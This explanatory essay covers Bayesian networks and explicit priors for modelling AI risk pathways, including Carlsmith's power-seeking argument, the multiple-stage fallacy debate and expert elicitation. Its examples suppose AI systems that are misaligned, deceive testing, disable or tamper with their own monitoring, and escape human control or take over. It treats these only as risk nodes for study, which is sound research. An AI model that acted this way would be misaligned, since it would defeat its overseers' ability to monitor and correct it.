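# Explicit prior probabilities in Bayesian networks of AI risk: eliciting them, justifying them and using them to disagree well

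## What a Bayesian network of an AI risk pathway contains

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain events, together with a table of probabilities for each event. AI risk researchers use these networks to estimate the probability of an outcome such as a crippling AI-assisted cyberattack or the escape of an AI system from human control. They break the outcome down into the events that would have to come before it (a *risk pathway*), assign probabilities to each, and calculate the probability of the outcome from them. Anyone who finds the result implausible can check the tables for the probabilities that led to it.

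Most of these events have little or no track record, so many of the probabilities come from expert judgement. Other people have little reason to accept a judgement stated without justification. This is why there is interest in explicit *priors*, which are probabilities that people write down, defend and open to challenge before the evidence comes in.

### Degrees of belief

Bayesians treat a probability as a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. They can therefore assign a probability to the first catastrophe caused by an AI system, even though there is no long series of trials, like throws of a die, from which to measure a frequency. Two people with different information can hold different degrees of belief about the same event without either having made a mistake. Each person's beliefs must still be coherent,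 so someone who gives a safeguard a 30% chance of failing must give it a 70% chance of working. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats experts' probabilities as beliefs to revise when, for instance, new test results for an AI model come in. It also acknowledges the long-standing criticism that the choice of starting beliefs can be subjective.

Revising a belief takes one further notion. The *conditional probability* P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the degree of belief in A that goes with taking B as true. Its definition is

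P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Of all the probability that a person gives to B, this is the share in which A holds too. The same definition with A and B exchanged gives a second expression for P(A and B), and putting the two together yields *Bayes' rule*:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

The rule uses P(B | A) to calculate P(A | B). For example, a doctor who knows how often a disease causes a fever can work out how much a fever should raise suspicion of that disease. P(A) is the belief before the evidence B, and P(A | B) is the belief after it, called the *posterior*.

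### Four events and their tables

A small network might contain four events. R is intense competitive pressure among AI developers. D is the deployment of a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. S is a failure of safeguards, meaning that the monitoring and testing in place would not catch such a system. H is severe harm. Arrows run from R to D and S because developers in a hurry may train and test systems carelessly. Arrows also run from D and S to H. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

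| Event | Events with arrows into it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| R: intense competitive pressure | none | 0.5 |
| D: a misaligned system is deployed | R | 0.4 with R; 0.1 without R |
| S: safeguards fail to catch it | R | 0.5 with R; 0.1 without R |
| H: severe harm | D, S | 0.5 with both D and S; otherwise 0 |

Each event is a *node*. The nodes with arrows into it are its *parents*, and a node without parents, here only R, is a *root node*. A node's *conditional probability table* gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The arrows may not form a loop. A node can also have states other than yes and no. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a node for the quality of an AI-generated attack payload, which has "expert-level" as one possible state. The probabilities of a node's states must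 add up to one.

The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones, because each is an assumption. There is no arrow between D and S, which implies that competitive pressure is the only reason the two tend to occur together. Once someone knows whether the pressure is there, learning about D should not change their belief about S. There is also no arrow directly from R to H, so pressure causes harm only through bad systems and weak safeguards. A critic could dispute either assumption without disputing any of the probabilities.

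These claims also save a great deal of work. Any probability for all four events together can be written as a product in which each event is conditional on all those before it, and the missing arrows allow most of the conditions to drop out:

P(R, D, S, H) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(S | R) × P(H | D, S).

*A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, a tutorial that uses a network of this shape (about a lawn, a sprinkler and rain), gives the general growth rates. A full table for *n* yes-or-no events grows as 2 to the power *n*, whereas the network's tables grow as *n* times 2 to the power *k*, where *k* is the largest number of parents of any node. For twenty events with at most three parents each, the full table has about a million entries and the network's tables have at most 160.

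The entries that remain are also easier to supply. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, observed that people judge quickly and reliably how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a given complication, but hesitate over the likelihood that many things are true at once. In a network, the expert supplies only small judgements of the first kind, and the probability that many things are true at once is calculated from them. Pearl also argued that people find it easier to say whether one thing is relevant to another than to say by how much, so a carefully drawn diagram is still somewhat useful even when its numbers are sloppy.

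### From the tables to a figure for severe harm

Severe harm requires both D and S, so the calculation begins with the probability that both occur. That probability has to be worked out separately for the cases with and without competitive pressure.

1. With R, the pair has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
2. Without R, it has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
3. Each of these worlds has probability 0.5, so overall the pair has probability 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105.
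4. Harm follows in half of such cases, so P(H) = 0.105 × 0.5 = 0.0525, or 5.25%.

Suppose an analyst skips the diagram and estimates the probabilities of D and S separately. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25% for D and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% for S. Multiplying them as though they were independent, and halving the result, gives 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 3.75%.

That product is too low, even though both its inputs were correct, because careless training and careless testing tend to occur together. The network's figure is 1.4 times as high. Of the 10.5 percentage points for D and S together, 10 come from the world with competitive pressure, which the averages of 25% and 30% don't show. The error can grow in longer chains than this one, which has only two failures with one common cause, although here the gap between 3.75% and 5.25% may look small beside the uncertainty in the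 inputs.

### What happens when evidence arrives

Suppose an investigation establishes that a developer has deployed a misaligned system, and nothing else. D is now certain. By Bayes' rule the probability of intense competitive pressure rises from 50% to

P(R | D) = 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 80%.

The new belief about R then changes the belief about the safeguards:

P(S | D) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

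Before the investigation, the probability of S was 30%. Now that D is certain, the probability of severe harm is 21%, half the updated probability of S. Discovering one failure is therefore a reason to expect the other, although no arrow joins them. Learning of D raises the probability of R, against the direction of the arrow, and this in turn raises the probability of S. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) gives this as a reason for using probability theory, which permits inference from causes to effects and from effects to causes within one calculus. If the investigators had known about the pressure from the start, discovering D would have left the probability of S unchanged at 50%.

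Common effects behave in the opposite way to common causes, which many people get wrong. If competitive pressure is certainly present and no severe harm has occurred, the probability that a misaligned system is in use is 33%. If an audit then shows that the safeguards would have missed such a system, the probability falls to 25%. It falls because the absence of harm is stronger evidence that there was no misaligned system when the safeguards would not have stopped one. Pearl's 1986 paper states the general rule that two causes of the same effect can be independent at first and become dependent once somebody learns about the effect.

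The distinction between seeing and doing, which Pearl (2011) draws in the short encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Networks*, matters when using a network to choose policies. Finding a misaligned system in use provides evidence about the conditions that produced it, but deliberately planting one as a test does not. To represent the planting, the analyst deletes the arrow from R to D and fixes D as true. The probability that the safeguards fail then stays at 30%, and the probability of severe harm is 15%, not 21%. Deleting the arrow makes sense only if the network's arrows represent causes. A network whose arrows only record which things tend to occur together can still support calculations from evidence, but it doesn't justify this calculation.

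### Three things called a prior

So far, "prior" has meant a belief held before some piece of evidence. In writing about networks, it can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about priors misunderstand each other when they have different ones in mind.

In the narrowest usage, "prior" refers only to the probability distribution of a root node. Jackson and colleagues use the word this way when they describe specifying prior distributions for root nodes and, separately, conditional distributions for all other nodes. In the example, the only prior of this kind is P(R) = 0.5.

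In a wider sense, a prior is any table entry that somebody sets before entering the evidence. Both the 0.5 for pressure and the 0.4 for a misaligned deployment under pressure are then priors. This sense is more useful for AI risk, because experts have to supply both numbers by judgement and a critic may want reasons for both. From here on, "prior" has this wider sense unless the text specifies root nodes. The 30% for S is not a prior in this sense, because it is a result of the calculation.

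Statisticians often use "prior" in another sense, to mean a distribution over what a table entry should be. An expert may say 0.4 for D given R but not be surprised if the right figure were 0.2 or 0.6. One way to record how firmly the expert holds the number, which Jackson and colleagues suggest for sparse data, is to give the judgement the weight of an imaginary set of observations. Suppose one expert's 0.4 counts as 4 misaligned systems in 10 imaginary deployments, and another's as 40 in 100. Both experts give the same entry and the same 5.25% for severe harm. Investigators then examine ten real deployments under competitive pressure and find no misaligned systems. The first expert's figure drops to 4 in 20, or 20%, while the second's drops only to 40 in 110, or about 36%. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree after the first real evidence, because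 the table doesn't record how firmly they hold those numbers.

### Where the practice comes from

People were breaking disasters into steps and multiplying the probabilities before Bayesian networks existed. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US nuclear regulator, the head of statistics at the Hanford plutonium works proposed in 1953 to treat a reactor disaster as a "chain of events", study each small malfunction or mistake separately, and combine the results. Eight months later General Electric, which ran the works, found that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data did not suit the method, and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

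A better tool, the *fault tree*, came from the Minuteman missile programme. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, identifying at each step which failures could cause it and whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. Its companion, the *event tree*, starts from an initial mishap and branches forwards as each safety system works or fails. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident with such methods. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's own advisers, was persuaded but uneasy, and wondered whether they dared attempt it. More than fifty people worked for three years on the study, which appeared in October 1975.

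In its own account of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the team with improving fault trees far beyond earlier efforts, but admits that limited data left the calculations uncertain and that the executive summary presented its very low accident probabilities too confidently. Critics attacked the numbers, even though engineers in this field could at least draw on a growing body of operating data for reactor components.

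Bayesian networks have a different origin, which Pearl's encyclopedia entry traces to work in the late 1970s on how readers combine what they expect with what they see on the page. Pearl chose the words "belief" and "Bayesian" partly to stress that the numbers come from judgement. A simple fault tree would put D and S side by side under H. The network adds a place for their common cause and a procedure for updating on evidence. An analyst can also build a common cause into a fault tree, but has to remember to do so. Using the stand-alone probabilities of the two failures gives 3.75% again.

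### Why AI risk researchers want explicit priors

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies two advantages of Bayesian networks for AI. A network shows which events depend on which, whereas simpler models of cyber risk often treat events as independent. Test results, attack exercises and reported incidents can also all be used to revise the same set of beliefs. The paper also identifies drawbacks. Larger networks need more computation and more entries, and it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers (ones that match how often the events happen) from experts.

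*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct call for work on the priors themselves. It applies the nuclear industry's approach to AI systems, with some reservations, because a modern AI model can't be divided into components with known failure rates and may fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. For a single pathway, assessors multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. They place the result in a band, typically a factor of ten wide, because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest a precision that nobody has. By that standard, the second decimal in 5.25% is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

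Wisakanto and colleagues' scheme uses Bayesian networks where pathways overlap, such as when competitive pressure contributes to several of them. They find the existing tools inadequate and call for standard ways of building such networks, including processes for "eliciting, perturbing, validating, and constructively debating" the priors. In the example, eliciting means getting from an expert the 0.4 probability of a misaligned deployment under pressure, using a procedure that does not distort the answer. Perturbing means changing the 0.4 and seeing how the 5.25% changes. Validating means checking the 0.4 against the available evidence, which may be very limited for events of this kind.

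Debate is the use of explicit priors with the least precedent in engineering. Two assessors who put severe harm at 5% and at 20% can do little more than repeat their figures. If both have filled in the same tables, they may discover that they agree about competitive pressure and safeguards, and differ only over how often a rushed developer deploys a misaligned system. Wisakanto and colleagues expect explicit priors to provide a focal point where assessors can state their differing beliefs and discuss the evidence behind them. They present this as a reasonable expectation but report no trial of it. It also requires both assessors to accept the same four events and the same arrows.

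## Choosing the events and the arrows between them

Analysts usually build a network in the order Jackson and colleagues describe: defining the nodes, drawing the arrows, specifying the probabilities and validating the result. The diagram comes before the numbers because it determines which questions the experts will answer. Suppose experts have estimated how often safeguards fail under competitive pressure. If an analyst later adds an arrow to show that a misaligned system also affects the safeguards, the experts have to estimate how often safeguards fail when such a system is also running. In their report on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues warn that such choices of structure are difficult to revisit.

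Drawing the diagram also involves assumptions about which events affect each other. Suppose a critic of the four-event network thinks that a misaligned system may tamper with the monitoring around it, and so adds an arrow from D (deployment of such a system) to S (failure of safeguards). The expert had said that safeguards fail in 50% of cases under competitive pressure. The critic can accept this and split it into 80% with a misaligned system and 30% without one. Since 40% of developers under pressure deploy such a system, the average is still 50%. The new arrow raises the probability of severe harm from 5.25% to 8.25% without contradicting any of the expert's answers, because nobody had asked the expert whether D affects S.

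*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks partly because they make such assumptions visible, but the assumptions still need defending. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection.

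### What makes a usable node

A node should describe an event that somebody could later check, with a date attached, and its states should cover every possibility without overlapping. "A misaligned system is deployed" is too vague to check and has no date. One expert could give it 60%, thinking of any chatbot that flatters its users, while another gives it 10%, thinking of a system that resists shutdown. A better version might be "By the end of 2030, an outside investigation finds that a publicly released AI system disabled its own monitoring." If a node for the quality of an attack payload has only the states "novice" and "expert-level", an expert who expects something in between has no state to assign that probability to.

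The better version is more precise, but it leaves out misaligned systems that no investigation ever catches. The analyst can add a separate node for detection, or accept a vaguer event and a greater risk of misunderstanding. In cybersecurity, analysts can take some of their events from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control over AI, so analysts of that risk have to define their own events.

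### Carlsmith's six propositions

The best-known attempt to do so, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), divides one route to existential catastrophe into a chain of six propositions, all with the deadline 2070. Each proposition's probability assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The propositions concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

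| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
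| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the third proposition at 40%, for example, because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment and thought that successful deception by an AI system was a fairly specific behaviour. He also put the fifth at 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from disempowering everyone. He rounded the total to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% in a note in the report.

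Some of the propositions make better nodes than others. The fourth has a threshold in dollars, but "much harder" in the third has no agreed measure, and the sixth is partly a value judgement that no observation could settle. Carlsmith conceded that the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting, and that people who disagreed about one might be interpreting it differently. He used numbers to make disagreement more productive than it would be with a phrase like "significant risk".

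The shared deadline causes a less obvious problem, because a yes-or-no node for "by 2070" doesn't distinguish early arrival from late. Everything else has forty years to happen if the systems become feasible in 2030, but only two if they become feasible in 2068. Readers who now consider the first proposition settled can replace 65% with 100%, which gives an overall probability of 7.9%, but an early arrival may also change the other five numbers.

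The six numbers can be multiplied without assuming that the events are independent, because each is conditional on the earlier propositions. The four-event example can also be written as a chain, with 25% for D, 42% for S given D, and 50% for harm given both, which multiply to the network's 5.25%. The network calculates the 42%, but a person filling in a chain has to guess it, and someone who guesses 30% gets 3.75% again.

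### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of chains think that people make this kind of mistake routinely. Their standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. According to the wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The entry accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the start. The error was more likely in the probabilities for the later stages, since a candidate who has already passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster had thought.

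Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, turned this into a general objection, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes and then answers. He argues that people may multiply stand-alone probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who avoid this mistake find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening. People also overlook other routes to the outcome and prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing more stages. For example, six steps that should each get 90% multiply to 53%, but if a cautious expert lowers each to 80%, the result is 26%.

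Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applied the objection to the six propositions. If people give each step about 50% in order to seem reasonably uncertain, six steps lead to 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that most of it came from the format. Carlsmith had also restated the argument as a list of ways in which humanity might be fine, and reached 95%. Soares did not find this reassuring, because any one item on that list is enough for survival, so a long list pushes the answer up. A fairer check would be to list conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. If it needs at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is 22.5%.

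### How much of the objection survives

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and offered a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise version gives, whereas the shorter chain should give a higher number if the objection is right. This is a weak test because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent and admitted to being used to the original six premises. Soares's own numbers are somewhat better evidence for the effect. They came to 77% on the three premises and 69% on the six, for which Soares chose the probabilities off the cuff.

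The same figures show that the format cannot explain most of the disagreement. On the three-premise version, Soares gave 95% to two premises that Carlsmith put at 35% and 20%. As Soares acknowledged, they disagree about how difficult alignment is and what happens if it fails. Other reviewers of the report also differed widely on its propositions.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do require many things to go a certain way. For example, it is right to assign a tiny probability to the prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If a single factor makes several steps more likely, the analyst should make that factor a premise. Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff (a rapid jump in AI capabilities) and general civilisational incompetence as candidates.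 In a network, these would be root nodes with arrows to several of the six propositions. Carlsmith also conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might go together more often than the 40% estimate allowed.

Soares and Carlsmith still disagreed about how much of the risk comes from routes that the premises omit. Soares expected some catastrophes to come from surprising violations of the premises, for instance when somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith agreed that such cases exist, which makes the total a lower bound, but doubted that they made up close to half of the risk. He also pointed out that Soares's chain for survival works only if humanity needs all three conditions, and that there is surely some chance of surviving without one of them.

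Kaufman had a personal interest in the dispute, because Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an egregious case. Kaufman answered that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. But Kaufman accepted that it is very hard to imagine earlier steps succeeding and fully adjust later probabilities for the surprise. An earlier version of the estimate had also included so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of causing failure. Kaufman defended the method by noting that businesses estimate sales from the share of visitors who pass each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure each step, though, and nobody can yet do that for Carlsmith's fifth proposition.

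Kaufman also observed that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, and asked for more. That is still a fair complaint, because although chains can go wrong in these ways, two cases do not show that chains are usually too low, or by how much. A list of alternative routes can err in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that many small overestimates can inflate such a list. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, and at 10% each they give 65%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's work as conjunctive and Soares's later work as disjunctive, so each format tends to err towards its user's conclusion. An analyst can reduce both errors by asking experts to describe how the earlier steps came about before they estimate the next one.

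### A network with eleven nodes

Another specialist in modelling uncertain inference, who disclaimed expertise in AI, tried to replace Carlsmith's chain with a full Bayesian network. The case for doing so began with a toy example. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is. The probability that somebody builds it is 24%. Now add a second parent, the incentive to build, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, somebody builds it with a probability of 90% when there is an incentive and 5% when there is none. The total becomes

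0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.3 × 0.56 = 16.8%.

The two calculations differ because they use different probabilities that somebody builds AGI if it is feasible. The first uses 80%, while the numbers in the second imply 56%. Had the expert said 56% at the start, the short chain would also have given 16.8%, so the comparison does not support the modeller's conclusion that leaving out the incentive caused an overestimate. Unpacking the 80% usefully revealed an inconsistency, but it does not show which number was wrong or that chains overestimate.

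The inconsistency may even come from a missing arrow from feasibility to incentive. The calculation assumes that an incentive is equally likely whether or not AGI is feasible. If investors are keener on things that can be built, the incentive might have a probability of 88% in worlds where AGI is feasible and 48% in the others. That still averages to 60%, the total returns to 24%, and all of the original numbers are compatible.

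The full model is organised around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal trial. A misaligned AGI can cause a catastrophe only if somebody has built it and it has the means (enough power), the motive (a misaligned goal) and the opportunity (escape from human control). Five root nodes feed into these conditions, including whether developers can recognise the system's dangerous features. The modeller drew the inputs 10,000 times for each year from distributions around the central estimates, so that uncertainty about the inputs carried through to the results. The resulting probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070 (standard deviation 1.25 percentage points) and 6.53% by 2100 (standard deviation 4.32 percentage points).

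The central values for 2070 nearly reproduce the first figure by hand.

1. AGI is feasible to build (65%) and has a viable design (65%), which gives 42%.
2. The surrounding systems are vulnerable enough for an AGI to cause a catastrophe (20%), which leaves 8.5%.
3. The AGI has a misaligned goal and can escape control (47% for the two together), which leaves 4.0%.
4. Somebody builds it and the catastrophe follows (40%, averaged over whether developers want to deploy it), which leaves 1.6%.

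Most of the difference between this total and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the inputs. The 65% for a viable design is Carlsmith's figure for the first proposition, which already covered whether such systems would be possible and affordable. Multiplying it by a separate 65% for feasibility counts much the same doubt twice, and removing the second factor raises the total to 2.4%. The 20% for vulnerable systems, which the modeller recommended researching further, matters even more, because raising it to 60% would triple the total.

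Developers' poor understanding of the surrounding system is a common cause of misaligned goals and loss of control, but including it in the network only raises the joint probability from 46% to 47%. The arrows into developers' incentive make a considerable difference. In the tables, developers have a 1% chance of wanting an AGI if they can see that it is misaligned and uncontrollable, and an 80% chance if they cannot. If the incentive stayed at 80% regardless, the total would be 2.9%. Readers who believe that competition would push developers ahead anyway would do better to dispute those arrows before any of the root nodes.

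### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started from disagreements about advanced AI. In 2021 it began publishing a map of the disputed hypotheses, which extended a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The nodes include many *cruxes*, questions whose answers would substantially narrow the gap between two people's final estimates. One example is whether advanced AI will act as an agent. The answer affects whether it would try to modify itself, which affects how quickly its abilities might grow and therefore how likely a catastrophe is. Other parts of the map cover hardware, analogies with human evolution, safety research and several ways of losing control.

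The map was meant to be the first half of the project, and in the second half the team would collect probabilities from experts, let users substitute their own, and calculate the chances of the various outcomes. At the launch, the second half was still largely a plan. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the series, asked readers what would be useful and how to proceed. The abstract of the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that "can incorporate" probability estimates, but gives no results from a survey of experts. The team did build a demonstration, and *Context and Theoretical Foundations* notes that the demonstration used Carlsmith's model as its "inside view", the estimate that comes from reasoning through the details. The project is therefore good evidence that researchers can map a debate of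 this size, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can then assign probabilities to the map.

The team drew the map as an influence diagram in Analytica, a program for decision models, rather than as a large Bayesian network. They objected that a network requires eliciting a great many values, handles continuous quantities awkwardly, and needs large revisions whenever an assumption of conditional independence fails. In Analytica, a node can be any formula of the nodes that feed it, and parts of the model can be left undefined until later. The arrows show which information goes into each estimate and need not represent causes.

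The drawback of this flexibility is that calculations run only in the direction of the arrows. In the four-event network, learning that a developer had deployed a misaligned system raised the probability of competitive pressure from 50% to 80%. MTAIR's software needs a separate formula to make that inference. Independence also remains a problem, because a simulation that draws two inputs separately treats them as independent, even if nobody has stated that assumption.

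### Loops, omissions and detail

Feedback loops in AI risk do not fit into either kind of diagram without extra work. Arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but competitive pressure leads to hasty deployments, which increase the pressure on rivals. Attackers and defenders also keep responding to each other. An analyst can unroll such a loop over time, with pressure in 2027 affecting deployment in 2027, which affects pressure in 2028, but every added year needs another set of nodes and more probabilities. As alternatives, Jackson and colleagues mention keeping a static model and revising it often, or simulating the individual actors. Participants at their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep its models up to date.

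No diagram includes every route to harm. In the four-event network, severe harm has a probability of zero unless D and S both occur. If other routes cause harm in 1% of the cases where D and S don't both occur, the total rises from 5.25% to 6.1%. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds for this reason. Such estimates can still help to compare safety measures, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound. They may not even be lower bounds if the probabilities for the included routes are too high.

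Adding events to improve coverage creates more relationships to consider. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, ten have 45, and twenty have 190. The probability tables also grow. Participants were sceptical that the available data justify very detailed models, whose results may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Splitting a node is most worthwhile when there is separate evidence about its parts, or when two experts agree about one part and disagree about the other. Otherwise, it mainly adds more numbers to guess.

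Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field will need several models with different structures. Similar results across these models should increase confidence in the result, and where the results differ, comparing the models may show which structural assumption is responsible. Models that give different estimates of a risk can still produce the same ranking of safety measures. But similar results are much weaker evidence when the models share inputs. Several probabilities in the eleven-node network come from Carlsmith, so the two totals are not independent estimates of the same risk.

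## Asking experts for probabilities

Once analysts have settled on a diagram, they need experts to supply probabilities, but many experts prefer words. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, lectured in Toronto on the dangers of AI. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). By a takeover he meant something like AI systems overpowering governments.

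One listener may take "high risk" to mean 5%, which would be alarming for an event of this kind, and another may take it to mean 60%. Christiano's other statements don't settle what he meant. He told the audience that any figure would only express a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The same article gives his September estimates of a catastrophic loss of control as 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the lectures he also put the chance of a takeover at about a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can, though he hopes they will do better than that (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), reports a 1 in 3 chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow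 the government within a year if there is no slowdown.

These numbers may all be consistent, because they concern different events under different conditions. But an analyst with a node for "takeover within three years" could not use any of them without guessing. It is also hard to tell whether Christiano had become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September he spoke of a "meaningful risk", and nobody else knows how much higher a probability he means by "high" than by "meaningful".

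American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, had odds of about 65:35 in mind. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

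Defining probability words in advance doesn't ensure that people read them as intended. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from the panel's reports and found that they read such phrases as much closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, even with those definitions at hand. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better. Numbers also let experts learn from their mistakes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas experts who predict ten times the damage have reason to review their prediction if nothing changes.

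### Before the first estimate

The analyst first has to find people who know about each node. Someone who tests AI safeguards may have little insight into how a company's board reacts to competitors, so even the four-event network might need two panels. It helps if each panel includes people from different fields and employers, since experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. The analyst then gives everyone the diagram, the definitions, the relevant data and an explanation of how their probabilities will be used.

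Training usually includes practice questions with known answers, so that experts can see how often their intervals miss the truth. Analysts sometimes use the results later to give some experts more weight than others. The training can be short. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a course of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over an untrained group in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments.

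Wording the question takes more work. In the four-event network, the probability of a misaligned deployment under competitive pressure was 0.4. To elicit this probability, an analyst could ask, "Imagine 100 AI developers that each halve their planned safety testing to release before a competitor. In how many cases would an outside investigation find, within two years, that the released system had disabled its own monitoring?" This wording specifies the condition, the event and the period, and the expert can answer with a count.

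Even a carefully worded question can leave gaps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause. Six people had first tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and their comments led the team to raise the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The category below still ended at $10 billion, and one of the experts asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The same expert remarked that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, this would count as a catastrophe even in a flourishing society.

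The second complaint is about whether benefits should offset losses. Vasco Grilo raised a related question, in a comment on a forum post by Slattery (2026), one of the study's researchers, about how much the answers would change if they covered harm from all sources, not just AI. An analyst who wants to know how much AI adds to the probability of a harm has to ask for that probability both with and without AI.

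### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In an open meeting, the first or most senior speaker can pull everyone else's numbers towards their own. Three widely used procedures therefore start with private estimates, but they differ in what the experts do next.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects experts' estimates and reasons, removes the names and sends everyone a summary. The experts then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) had seven experts estimate how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the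 lowest after five rounds. Nobody has been able to check whether the final estimates were accurate.

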